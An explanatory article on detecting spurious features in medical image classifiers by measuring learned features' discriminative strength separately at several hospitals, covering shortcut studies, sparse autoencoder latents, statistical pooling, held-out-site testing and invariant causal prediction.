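# Testing medical image classifiers for spurious features by comparing hospitals

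## What is a spurious feature, and why look for it across hospitals?

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image of a patient, such as a chest X-ray, an MRI slice or a picture of stained tissue, and returns a score for how likely the image is to show a given disease. Developers build one by training a neural network. They collect thousands of images, each with a label (pneumonia or no pneumonia, say), and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its scores agree well with the labels. Earlier programs measured image properties that engineers had chosen by hand, such as edges and colour patterns. A deep network learns the properties during training, building them up in layers from the raw pixels (Carloni, 2025, *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*).

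A learned feature is any quantity that a trained network computes from an image. It can be the activation of one neuron, which is the number that a single unit of the network outputs for that image. It can also be a direction in the activations, which is a weighted sum over many neurons. Or it can be a latent of a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that represents the activations using many units, called latents, of which only a few are active at a time.

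Training does not restrict a classifier's learned features to anatomy. One feature may respond to fluid in a lung, and others to the make of the scanner, a marker a technician placed on the patient, or a tube a doctor inserted. If the marker is correlated with the label in the training images, a feature that detects it can lower the error, just as one that detects the disease does. A *real feature* is a learned feature that responds to a change the disease itself produces in the image. A *spurious feature*, or shortcut, is a learned feature that predicts the label through something other than the disease's appearance.

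The usual way of checking a classifier does little to reveal whether it relies on spurious features. Developers divide their labelled images into a training set, used to fit the network; a validation set, used during development to choose settings and decide when to stop training; and a test set, used only at the end. Often all three come from one *site*, a hospital or institution whose images share equipment, procedures and patient population. If a scanner mark accompanies disease in the training set, it then does so in the test set too, and a classifier that uses the mark scores well. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) warn that such a test score often fails to carry over to new clinical data. Internal testing uses new images from the training site, while external testing uses images from a site that contributed nothing to training. External testing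 is also called external validation, but it does not involve the validation set.

### The direction of cause

Writers on this subject often call real features "causal", although in diagnosis these image features are usually effects of the disease. Pneumonia changes the lung, which changes the X-ray, and the classifier infers the disease from the image. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call predicting a cause from its effect anticausal prediction. In their handwriting example, a person intends to write a 7 and produces an image of it, from which a program infers the intended digit.

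To find out which direction applies, Castro and colleagues ask whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. A biopsy result for melanoma, a skin cancer, would stay the same however someone edited the photograph, because the laboratory examines the tissue. The biopsy label therefore stands for the disease that gave the lesion its look. But a dermatologist who rates a lesion "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" by eye could well rate an edited image differently, so in that case the image causes the label. Castro and colleagues point out that labels extracted from radiology reports are harder to place, since the radiologist may have known the patient's blood results as well as seen the picture. This affects which features count as "real", because a classifier trained on reports predicts what radiologists write, and a feature can follow their wording without following the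 disease.

Whether a feature predicts the label, whether the classifier relies on it, and whether the disease produces it are three different questions that are easy to confuse. A feature predicts the label if its values differ between diseased and healthy images, and its *discriminative strength* at a site is how well it separates them. *Reliance* is how much the classifier's output changes when someone changes the feature.

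A network can compute a quantity that separates two scanners perfectly and give it no weight in the final score, so prediction does not imply reliance. A classifier that relies on a scanner mark will also keep relying on it at a hospital where the mark has no connection with illness and so cannot predict it. Even a feature that is both predictive and relied on may not be real. Schölkopf and colleagues cite the correlation between storks and human births. Stork counts may predict the birth rate quite well, but bringing in storks would not raise it. Conversely, a network may compute a real sign of disease that the classifier barely uses because an easier cue already fits the labels.

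### How a shortcut arises

Shortcuts arise when hospitals image sick and healthy patients differently. For example, staff bring a portable X-ray machine to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The patient's condition therefore affects both the choice of machine and the odds of disease, so any trace the machine leaves in the image will predict disease, though neither causes the other.

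The best-known demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network run by Indiana University. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). The researchers trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for external testing.

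They scored each network by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The NIH network reached 0.750 on NIH images and 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. The Mount Sinai network reached 0.802 on Mount Sinai images and 0.717 on NIH images. Both did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from their own hospital, within wide margins of error. The network trained on both hospitals looked much better than either, with 0.931 on a pooled test set from the two, but it fell to 0.815 on Indiana images.

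The score of 0.931 on the pooled images is odd, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Pooling adds pairs in which a patient with pneumonia from one hospital is compared with a patient without it from the other, and a program that can recognise the hospital can rank most of these pairs correctly. Going by the two hospitals' pneumonia rates, about nine in ten of the pneumonia images in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the rest came from NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients only by their hospital's average pneumonia rate, without using the images, would score 0.861.

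The hospital was very easy to recognise from the image. A separate network, trained to name the source of an image, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Part of the evidence was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would have done little to hide the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

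A network can identify the hospital from an image, but a pneumonia classifier may not use that information, so the researchers tested whether it does. They drew five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai, 10,000 from NIH and 5% pneumonia overall. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, pooled test set from both | AUC, Indiana |
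|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates are equal, the internal and external scores agree. As the rates move apart, the internal score rises but the score at Indiana does not. It is less certain whether the classifiers got worse at Indiana, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the confidence intervals overlap. Differences in labelling could also explain the gaps in the original data. The labels came from reports, and Mount Sinai's labelling counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. But in the engineered cohorts the gap appears whichever hospital has the higher pneumonia rate, even when nearly all the cases carry NIH labels, so loose labelling at Mount Sinai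 cannot be the full explanation.

The same thing can happen inside a single hospital. Among Mount Sinai's portable radiographs, 41.1% of those from inpatient wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. A network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 test images. The researchers noticed the inversion only afterwards, when they checked the images by hand.

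### Breaking the association

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) deliberately built shortcuts into a dataset drawn from breast MRI scans of more than 900 patients at one university hospital. All of the patients had breast cancer, so the task was to tell slices that contain tumour from slices that do not. They set aside 150 patients at random as a test set. They then arranged the training and validation images so that every tumour slice came from a scanner with a 1.5-tesla magnetic field and every tumour-free slice came from a 3-tesla scanner.

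Two standard networks, ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, both reached 99% accuracy on the validation set. On the test set, where field strength was no longer correlated with the label, they scored 52% and 55%, close to chance. Networks trained on random splits of the same data scored lower in validation (71% to 79%) but much higher on the test set (77% to 82%). In a second rigged dataset, where tumour slices faced up and the others faced down, both networks scored 100% in validation and 52% on the test set. Won and colleagues repeated the two experiments ten times with different patients and got nearly the same results each time. They also judged that nobody could tell a 1.5-tesla image from a 3-tesla one by eye, so a radiologist looking through the training data would not have noticed the difference in field strength.

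Other attributes reduced test accuracy less. It stayed between 69% and 77% when the researchers split the data so that ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery correlated with the label. They used the same method to create each correlation, so presumably a cue also has to be easy to detect in the image before a classifier learns it instead of the disease.

All the SpurBreast images, including the test set, came from one hospital, and data in which the association no longer held were enough to expose the shortcut. But to build such data, a developer has to know which association to break, and Won and colleagues had to look through more than 100 recorded attributes to find theirs. Data from a second hospital may break the association even if nobody has identified it, because scanners, habits and patients differ between hospitals. This is the main reason to compare hospitals. The comparison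 can fail, since some shortcuts, such as the chest tubes that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, exist nearly everywhere. A fall in overall accuracy at the second hospital also does not identify the feature at fault, so the check in question ranks individual learned features by their discriminative strength at one hospital and then measures the same features at another.

Comparisons of this kind need images that researchers have sorted by hospital. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, published ten datasets for testing models on unfamiliar data, and one of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, consists of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at five hospitals in the Netherlands. Each image is a patch of 96 by 96 pixels cut from a microscope slide, and the label records whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour, according to outlines that pathologists drew on the slide.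 The split runs by hospital:

- three hospitals for training (302,436 patches, with another 33,560 from the same slides for internal validation)
- a fourth hospital for external validation (34,904 patches)
- a fifth hospital for the test (85,054 patches), which the researchers picked because its patches looked the most different

Laboratories dye tissue before viewing it under a microscope, and differences in this staining account for most of the variation between the hospitals. A network trained in the ordinary way averaged 93.2% accuracy on the internal validation patches, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Harder tissue does not fully explain the low accuracy at the fifth hospital, because when Koh and colleagues moved one of its slides into the training set, accuracy on its remaining slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

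The shortcut from the pneumonia study would not help a classifier here, because half of the patches from every hospital show tumour. The researchers balanced them this way, and knowing the hospital therefore gives no clue to the label. But the balance need not hold within each slide, so a slide's tint can still correlate with its share of tumour. The fall in accuracy could also come from real features that a new stain distorts, and the accuracy figures alone don't show which cause is responsible.

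The result at the fifth hospital depends a lot on chance. Across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, accuracy there had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many kinds of model on this dataset and found that those with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the unseen one. They suggest this may be because patches from the same slide resemble each other, making the test set effectively smaller than it looks. When they tested the idea on ordinary photographs by replacing varied test images with altered copies of a few, the spread between models grew.

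The roughly 450,000 patches come from only 50 slides, ten per hospital. Patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scan, and slides with large tumours supply more patches than the others. So although a feature's strength at the fifth hospital is computed over 85,054 patches, which makes it very precise for those ten slides, it is only a rough estimate for the hospital as a whole.

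## How are learned features ranked by their strength across hospitals?

To rank features, a developer needs a trained classifier and labelled images from at least two hospitals. The procedure has six steps.

1. Extract the features. The developer runs every image through the network and records each feature's value, which gives a table with one row per image and one column per feature.
2. Fix them. After this point nobody retrains or adjusts the network, the autoencoder or the chosen directions, so each column holds the same computation at every hospital.
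3. Measure how well each feature separates diseased from healthy images, separately at each hospital.
4. Combine each feature's strengths into one number, for instance by taking the smallest.
5. Sort the features by that number.
6. Filter the list, by dropping the features below a cut-off or setting them aside for inspection.

Step 3 keeps each hospital's data separate because a feature that only identifies the hospital can look strong in pooled data, as happened in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues.

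Leo, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Stable and discriminating features are predictive of cancer presence and Gleason grade*, came closest to this procedure but used hand-designed features instead of learned ones. They measured 242 properties of prostate tissue, such as the shape of its glands and the texture of the image, in samples from 212 patients at four American hospitals. For each property, they computed an AUC at each hospital and averaged the four. They also gave each property an instability score, the share of comparisons between hospitals in which its values in non-cancerous tissue differed significantly. To choose features for a classifier, they discarded those with an instability score above 0.25 and picked the most discriminating of the rest.

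A feature can be unstable in this sense without losing strength. If a new scanner adds the same amount to a feature in every image, the feature's values differ between hospitals, but the gap between diseased and healthy images stays the same. Conversely, a mark might appear on a tenth of healthy images at every hospital but on most diseased images at only one. It would be stable in healthy images and still lose its strength at the other hospitals. In the cancer detection task, Leo and colleagues found no apparent correlation between a feature's AUC and its instability.

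*Multisite evaluation of radiomic feature reproducibility and discriminability* (Chirra, Leo and colleagues, 2019) similarly compares single features across sites for prostate MRI. *An Automated Method for Artifical Intelligence Assisted Diagnosis of Active Aortitis* (2023) does so for inflammation of the aorta, which appears on PET scans as raised uptake of a radioactive sugar. Measures of uptake worked well in the training patients but mostly transferred poorly to patients from other institutions. The 90th percentile of uptake was the most useful of these measures in all three cohorts. *EXPOSE* (2026) instead ranks features by how well they reveal which scanner was used, and does not measure how well each one distinguishes the disease.

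### Neurons, probe directions and latents

Neurons are the easiest features to rank because the network already computes them, but one neuron often responds to several things. Le, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*, examined a network that turns each patch of tissue into 384 numbers. One of these numbers was higher for large cells, for cells that were not elongated, and for backgrounds that were purple rather than red. If two hospitals' slides differ in tint, such a neuron may lose some of its strength at the second hospital, and the drop will not show whether colour or cell size caused it.

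A probe is a small linear classifier that a developer trains on the network's activations to predict something chosen in advance, such as whether a chest tube is visible. Its weights define a direction in the activations, which serves as the feature. The developer knows what the feature is meant to detect, but somebody has to think of each target and label images for it, so probes are little help against a shortcut that nobody suspects. A probe trained on the disease label itself gives a single direction, which can mix real and spurious signs.

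A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes the vector of activations x for an image, computes a longer vector of latents z, and tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vz + c

loss = average over images of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ )

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to reduce the loss. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second term is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most latents to zero for any given image. *SCALE* (2026) applies this loss to tiles of cancer slides, with 1,536 activations and 12,288 latents.

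Le and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 3,072 latents on their 384 numbers. The latent that best tracked plasma cells, a type of immune cell, had a correlation of 0.7 with the number of plasma cells in the patch and almost none with other cell types. The best of the original 384 numbers had a correlation of 0.29 and also tracked other cells. Other latents responded to marker ink or leftover brown stain. Such latents are useful here because a ranking can expose a shortcut only if one of the ranked features represents it.

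Before ranking, the developer drops the many latents that are zero for every image, because they have no spread and therefore no defined strength. In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 49,152 latents on images of blood cells, and about 57% of the latents stayed inactive even with a technique for reviving unused ones.

An autoencoder may also lose information that the classifier uses. *Mammo-SAE* (2025) replaced a mammogram network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, and the AUC fell by less than 2%. The loss was larger in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026), which used a network that processes coded clinical records. Its activations over the first 48 hours of intensive care were used to predict which patients would die. On one dataset, the AUC was 0.914 with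 the original activations and 0.836 with the latents. If the latents don't capture a shortcut, ranking them will not find it.

Sainsbury and colleagues also found that only 21% of latents recurred when they trained the autoencoder from three different random starting points. Each latent has a column in V, the direction along which it contributes to the reconstruction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes how researchers compare two runs. They match the columns of one run to those of the other by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) and count the matches above 0.7. Sainsbury and colleagues used the same threshold. Their 21% comes from clinical records, and the share for a medical image classifier could be higher or lower.

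Two latents with high cosine similarity may still function differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which matched latents in DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, recommends reporting how many matched pairs also have the same effect on the output.

Hospitals can still be compared despite the 21%, because step 2 fixes one autoencoder and every hospital's images go through it. *GeoSAE* (2026) trained an autoencoder on brain MRI from one Alzheimer's cohort and applied it unchanged to a second, where the latents' correlations with diagnosis closely resembled those in the first (r = 0.89). Between 11 and 29 latents in each layer were associated with the scanner's manufacturer. *Glyph* (2026) likewise recomputed latents from one discovery site at two external sites without retraining. But if a developer retrains the autoencoder, the top-ranked latent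 may have no counterpart in the new run, so it helps to repeat the ranking with autoencoders trained from several starting points and give more weight to latents that recur.

### Measuring strength at one hospital

The usual measure of strength is the standardised mean difference, d. If a feature averages m₁ in diseased images and m₀ in healthy ones, then

d = (m₁ − m₀) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation, the square root of the average variance within the two groups (weighted by group size). Dividing by s allows comparison between features on different scales. A d of 1 means that the two averages lie one standard deviation apart.

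The AUC also works for a single feature, with the feature's value in place of the classifier's score. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation s, the difference between a random diseased value and a random healthy one is itself normal, with mean m₁ − m₀ and standard deviation s√2. The chance that it is above zero is then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A d of 0 corresponds to an AUC of 0.5, 0.8 to about 0.71, and 2 to about 0.92.

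Latents are usually far from normally distributed, because most of their values are zero. For example, a binary latent might be on in 20% of diseased images and 2% of healthy ones. If the two groups are the same size, its d is 0.60, which the formula converts to an AUC of 0.66, but the true AUC, counting ties as half, is 0.59. For such features, the developer should compute the AUC directly from the ranks instead of converting it from d.

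Any measure of a feature's strength has to keep its sign. If a feature is higher in diseased images at one hospital (d = 1) and lower in diseased images at another (d = −1), its absolute strength is the same at both, but a classifier that learned to use it at the first would use it in the wrong direction at the second. Some common methods lose the sign. *Identification of CT radiomic features robust to acquisition and segmentation variations* (2024) tested single features of lung scans at two centres and inverted every odds ratio below one, so that all the associations appeared positive. Leo and colleagues fitted a new one-feature classifier within each hospital before computing its AUC. Because each classifier learns the direction separately, a feature that reverses between hospitals could still have a high average AUC.

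*Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kuznetsov, Kushnareva et al., 2025) gives a related example from outside medicine. Some latents helped detect machine-written text from many sources but performed worse than chance on text from some older language models. This can happen when a latent's association with the label reverses from one source to another.

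Some good features have higher values in healthy images. To treat these fairly, the developer finds the features whose strength is negative at the validation hospital and multiplies them by −1 at every hospital. The developer uses only the validation hospital to choose which features to flip, so a feature whose strength has the opposite sign at another hospital will have a negative strength there.

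### Counting patients instead of patches

A feature's strength at the fifth hospital in Camelyon17-WILDS is measured from 85,054 patches, but these come from only ten slides, which reduces the precision. If the feature's values in two patches from the same slide had a correlation of 0.1, and each slide had the same number of patches, the hospital's patches would give the feature's average about as precisely as 100 independent patches would. The effective number of patches is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of patches, m is the number per slide and ρ is the correlation.

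The standard remedy is to bootstrap by resampling whole slides or patients. The developer draws ten slides at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, keeps every patch from each drawn slide, and recomputes the strength, d. After a thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the d values give an interval for the strength. Resampling single patches instead would make the interval far too narrow. With only ten slides, the interval is rough even when the developer resamples whole slides.

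Another option is to reduce each patient's data to one value before measuring anything. Dasdelen and colleagues count how many patches of each cell image activate a latent, average the counts over each patient's images, and then average those values over the patients with a given disease. Leo and colleagues use only the largest region of each tissue class from each patient's slide.

### Combining the hospitals

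The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. In this example, a network detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays, and a developer measures the strength (d) of eight of its features at a validation hospital and at a held-out hospital.

| Feature | Validation strength | Held-out strength | Minimum (rank) | Mean (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 (1) | 1.95 (1) |
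| B | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 (2) | 1.55 (2) |
| C | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 (tied 6) | 0.65 (4) |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 (3) | 0.80 (3) |
| E | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 (4) | 0.45 (5) |
| F | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 (5) | 0.20 (6) |
| G | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 (tied 6) | 0.10 (7) |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 (8) | 0 (8) |

C ranks third by validation strength alone, but ties with G for sixth when ranked by the minimum. If its values are roughly normal, its AUC drops from 0.80 at the first hospital to 0.53 at the second. Ranking by the mean moves C down only one place, because its high strength at one hospital offsets its low strength at the other. The correlation between the two columns of strengths would summarise all eight features in one number, but it would not single out C.

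C and G have the same minimum, but C lost nearly all of its strength to reach it, while G was weak to begin with. A developer looking for shortcuts should therefore note the size of the drop as well as the minimum.

A feature's smallest measured strength tends to be lower than its true minimum, especially when there are many hospitals or small ones. This is because each measurement includes some error, and the smallest of several tends to be one whose error was negative. For example, suppose a feature has a true strength of 0.5 at each of ten hospitals. With 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients per hospital, its smallest measured strength will average about 0.28. With 20 of each, it will average about 0. Minimums from different numbers of hospitals are therefore not comparable, and one small hospital can give a good feature a low rank.

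A random-effects estimate, which medical researchers use to pool clinical trials, accounts for these errors. It treats a feature's measured strength at each hospital as the sum of an overall average, a true deviation for that hospital, and sampling error. The variance of the true deviations, τ², is estimated from how much the measured strengths differ beyond what sampling error would produce. Each hospital's measured strength is then weighted by 1/(v + τ²), where v is its sampling variance, so small hospitals count for less.

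In the constructed example, with 100 patients of each kind at both hospitals, a common version of this method (DerSimonian and Laird's) gives C an average strength of 0.65 (95% interval −0.43 to 1.73) and D an average of 0.80 (0.60 to 1.00). The two averages are close, as they were for the plain mean, but C's interval is too wide to predict its strength at a third hospital. Sorting by the lower end of the interval would put C last, even below H. That may be too harsh, since two hospitals give only one difference for estimating τ², so the interval is itself very uncertain.

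Developers can also require several things at once. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Image-Driven Phenotyping of Ovarian Tumor Cells using Optimized Dynamic Features*, filmed cancerous and healthy cells passing through a narrow channel at three flow rates, which played the part that hospitals play here. They measured the strength of 93 features by Cliff's delta, which equals 2 × AUC − 1 and so keeps its sign. To separate cancerous from healthy cells, they kept a feature only if

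- its sign was the same at all three flow rates,
- its bootstrap interval excluded zero at each of them, and
- both its mean and its minimum absolute strength were above the average for all features.

Twenty features passed the test. Its thresholds depend on which other features are in the pool, so adding a hundred useless features would make it easier to pass.

All of these rules rank features by how well they predict the label, which can differ from how much the classifier relies on them. In *From Training to Deployment*, Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026) propose a ranking based on reliance. They pick one site as a reference. At every other site, they replace a feature's values with values from the reference site and record how much the model's output changes on average. The feature's score is the variance of these average changes across sites divided by the square of their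 mean. A score of 0 means the output changed by the same average amount at every site, and a high score suggests a spurious feature. The method needs at least three sites, and real features can also get high scores if the mix of patients differs between hospitals. It recovered six of eight causal features in bike-sharing records, but Vlontzos and colleagues did not test it on images.

### Keeping a hospital back

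In the constructed table, the second hospital's strengths are held out only until someone uses them to make a choice. Once the developer drops C because its strength there is 0.1, the developer has used the second hospital to select features, and the remaining features will look stronger there than they should.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for features with no true strength. With 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients, their measured strengths scatter around 0 with a standard error of about 0.14. About 8% of them pass a cut-off of 0.2 at the second hospital. Those that pass have an average measured strength of 0.26 there and 0 at a third hospital.

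The more latents are ranked, the stronger the top one tends to look by chance. If all 12,288 latents in an autoencoder the size of SCALE's were useless and independent of one another, the best would still show a strength of about 0.55. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) raises the same objection to picking latents by their correlation with a label, because doing so does not control the share of false discoveries. *Glyph* applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the significance threshold stricter in proportion to the number of tests, and found that 397 of 4,285 candidate features remained associated with at least one medical outcome.

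A fair test needs a hospital that played no part in the choice. Few projects have enough hospitals to set one aside permanently, so researchers often hold one back, do all other work on the rest, test on the one held back, and repeat this for each hospital. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) reports such a leave-one-site-out test of classifiers for stomach tissue from five hospitals. One standard classifier's AUC ranged from 0.766 to 0.880 depending on which hospital was left out, a variation that an average would not show.

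Leo and colleagues used the same design, choosing five features at three hospitals and testing at the fourth. For telling cancer from healthy tissue, classifiers had an average AUC of 0.98 with or without the instability filter. For telling two grades of cancer apart, the filter raised the average from 0.71 to 0.74 and helped in 13 of 16 combinations of selection method and classifier. They set the cut-off of 0.25 beforehand, because choosing it by results at the left-out hospitals would have meant those hospitals were no longer held out.

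Nested leave-one-site-out testing allows a developer to tune the cut-off without this problem. With five hospitals, it goes as follows.

1. Set hospital 5 aside.
2. Among the other four, leave out one at a time. Train on the remaining three, rank and filter the features there using patients who were not in the training data, and measure the survivors at the fourth. Do this for every cut-off and every way of combining strengths under consideration.
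3. Choose the settings that did best on average over these four rounds.
4. Repeat the training, ranking and filtering with those settings on all four hospitals, and test once on hospital 5.
5. Start again with a different hospital set aside, until each of the five has had its turn.

This takes 25 rounds of training, 20 for choosing settings and five for the final tests. The autoencoder also has to be retrained from scratch in each round, because otherwise hospital 5's images would help define the features being tested. A pretrained network saves much of the computing, but the developer has to check that its training data did not include hospital 5's images.

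Each round produces a separate network, set of latents and ranking, and latents from different rounds may not match. The five final scores therefore measure how well the procedure works but don't validate any particular list of features. To test the list for one finished classifier, a developer needs images from another hospital whose data was not used at any stage.

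## Under what assumptions does a real feature keep its strength at another hospital?

In the ranking, a drop in strength counts as a sign that a feature is spurious. Whether that inference is sound depends on where the feature's strength comes from.

### A model of strength

Suppose that feature j responds to the disease and also to one acquisition condition, meaning something about how staff made the image, such as whether they used a portable machine. Its value in an image from hospital s is

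x = bₛ + aⱼ·y + cⱼ·m + noise

Here y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and m is 1 if the acquisition condition is present and 0 if not. The number aⱼ is the disease's own effect on the feature, and cⱼ is the feature's response to the condition. The hospital adds the offset bₛ to every image, perhaps because its scanner produces brighter images. The noise averages zero among diseased patients and among healthy patients.

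If the condition is present in a fraction pₛ of the diseased images and qₛ of the healthy ones, the feature's averages are

diseased: bₛ + aⱼ + cⱼpₛ

healthy: bₛ + cⱼqₛ

Subtracting the second from the first gives

difference = aⱼ + cⱼ(pₛ − qₛ) = aⱼ + cⱼgₛ

where gₛ is the difference in the condition's frequency between diseased and healthy images. The offset bₛ cancels, so it has no effect on strength. A scanner that multiplies every value by the same positive number has no effect either, because the difference and the spread within each class grow by the same factor. Extra noise does matter. It widens the spread and so lowers d for real and spurious features alike.

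With a spread of 1 at both hospitals, the difference in averages equals d. Features B, C and D from the constructed table could then arise like this:

| Feature | a | c | g, validation hospital | g, held-out hospital | Validation strength | Held-out strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.8 | 0 | any | any | 0.8 | 0.8 |

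B and C have different values of g because they respond to different conditions. C might respond to the trace of a portable machine that the validation hospital keeps mainly for its sickest patients and the held-out hospital uses for almost everyone. B might respond to a chest tube. Neither responds to the disease, and they are equally sensitive to their conditions. C loses its strength only because the two hospitals use the machine differently. B is also spurious, but it keeps almost all of its strength and ranks above D, the only real feature of the three.

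### What has to stay the same, and what has to change

Between hospital 1 and hospital 2, a feature's strength changes by

(a₂ − a₁) + c(g₂ − g₁)

If the disease has the same effect on the feature at both hospitals, the first bracket is zero. If g also differs between them, the whole change can be zero only when c is zero, which means that all of the feature's strength comes from the disease. A feature that keeps its strength is therefore real when aⱼ is constant and gₛ varies.

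If gₛ is the same at both hospitals, every feature with a constant aⱼ looks stable, whatever its c. If aⱼ changes, perhaps because the second hospital sees milder cases, a real feature can lose strength. Changes in aⱼ and gₛ can also cancel. For example, if a feature has c = 2 and its aⱼ falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while gₛ rises from 0.1 to 0.25, its strength is 1.0 at both hospitals, although at the second, half of that strength comes from the acquisition condition.

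Many features will be partly real and partly spurious. A feature with a = 0.8 and c = 1 that responds to the same portable machine as C would fall in strength from 1.4 to 0.85. The drop reveals the spurious part, but ranking features by their minimum strength would still put this one just above D.

A developer who knows g at both hospitals, because somebody recorded which images came from portable machines, can solve for the two unknowns:

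c = (d₁ − d₂) / (g₁ − g₂)

a = d₁ − c·g₁

For C this gives c = 1.1/0.55 = 2 and a = 0. For B it gives c = 0.1/0.05 = 2 and a = 0, so in principle even B's small drop is enough to identify it as spurious, but in practice the sampling error is too large. With 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients at each hospital, the difference between two strengths of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.2. Dividing by 0.55 gives a tolerable error of about 0.4 in C's c, but dividing by 0.05 gives an error of more than 4 in B's. So gₛ has to vary a lot between hospitals, and even more when each hospital has few patients.

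Real images also involve more than one acquisition condition, so the strength becomes a + c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ and so on, where the subscripts now number the conditions. Two hospitals are then no longer enough. If g falls by 0.3 for portable machines and rises by 0.3 for chest tubes from one hospital to the next, a feature that responds equally to both will keep its strength. Its strength would change at a third hospital where the changes in g don't cancel. In general, ruling out K conditions takes at least K + 1 hospitals, because each hospital after the first adds one comparison. A single latent that responds to these conditions would keep its strength across all the hospitals only by coincidence. But an algorithm that can choose any weighted sum of features can construct one that does, which matters for methods that train a classifier to be stable.

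### Invariant causal prediction

Statisticians had already used stability across settings to look for causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start with a target Y, a list of measured variables, and data from several environments, which could be hospitals. They assume that

Y = f(direct causes of Y, noise)

with the same f and the same distribution of noise in every environment, and with noise that is independent of the direct causes. Everything else may change, including how common each cause is. But nothing that differs between the environments may act on Y directly.

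Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps.

1. List every subset of the variables, including the empty one.
2. Predict Y from each subset, and test whether the prediction rule and the distribution of its errors are the same in every environment.
3. Keep the subsets that pass, and report only the variables that appear in all of them.

If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a subset, then with at least 95% probability every variable reported is a direct cause. This is because the true set of direct causes passes its test with at least 95% probability, and when it passes, any variable common to all the passing subsets must belong to it.

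The guarantee covers only false discoveries, so the method can still miss real causes. If two subsets with no variable in common both pass, it reports nothing, and with a single environment it practically always reports nothing. Peters and colleagues proved that it can identify all the causes in certain linear models, for example when, for each variable other than Y, there is an environment in which an experimenter set only that variable, to a value other than its usual average. Differences between hospitals seldom meet conditions like this.

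Across 100 simulated settings with 1,000 datasets each, the method kept its rate of false discoveries at the intended 5%, while every rival reached 40% or more in some settings. But its caution limited how often it recovered the exact set of causes. It was the best method at this in 23 settings, while LiNGAM, which exploits noise that does not follow a normal distribution, was best in 54.

The method is poorly suited to diagnosis, because image features do not directly cause a biopsy result. When the disease is equally common at every hospital, the empty subset of features should pass the test, and the method correctly reports no features, however well they predict the disease. When prevalence differs between hospitals, something outside the image has changed Y, and the assumption fails. The method is better suited to cases where Y is a radiologist's rating of the image.

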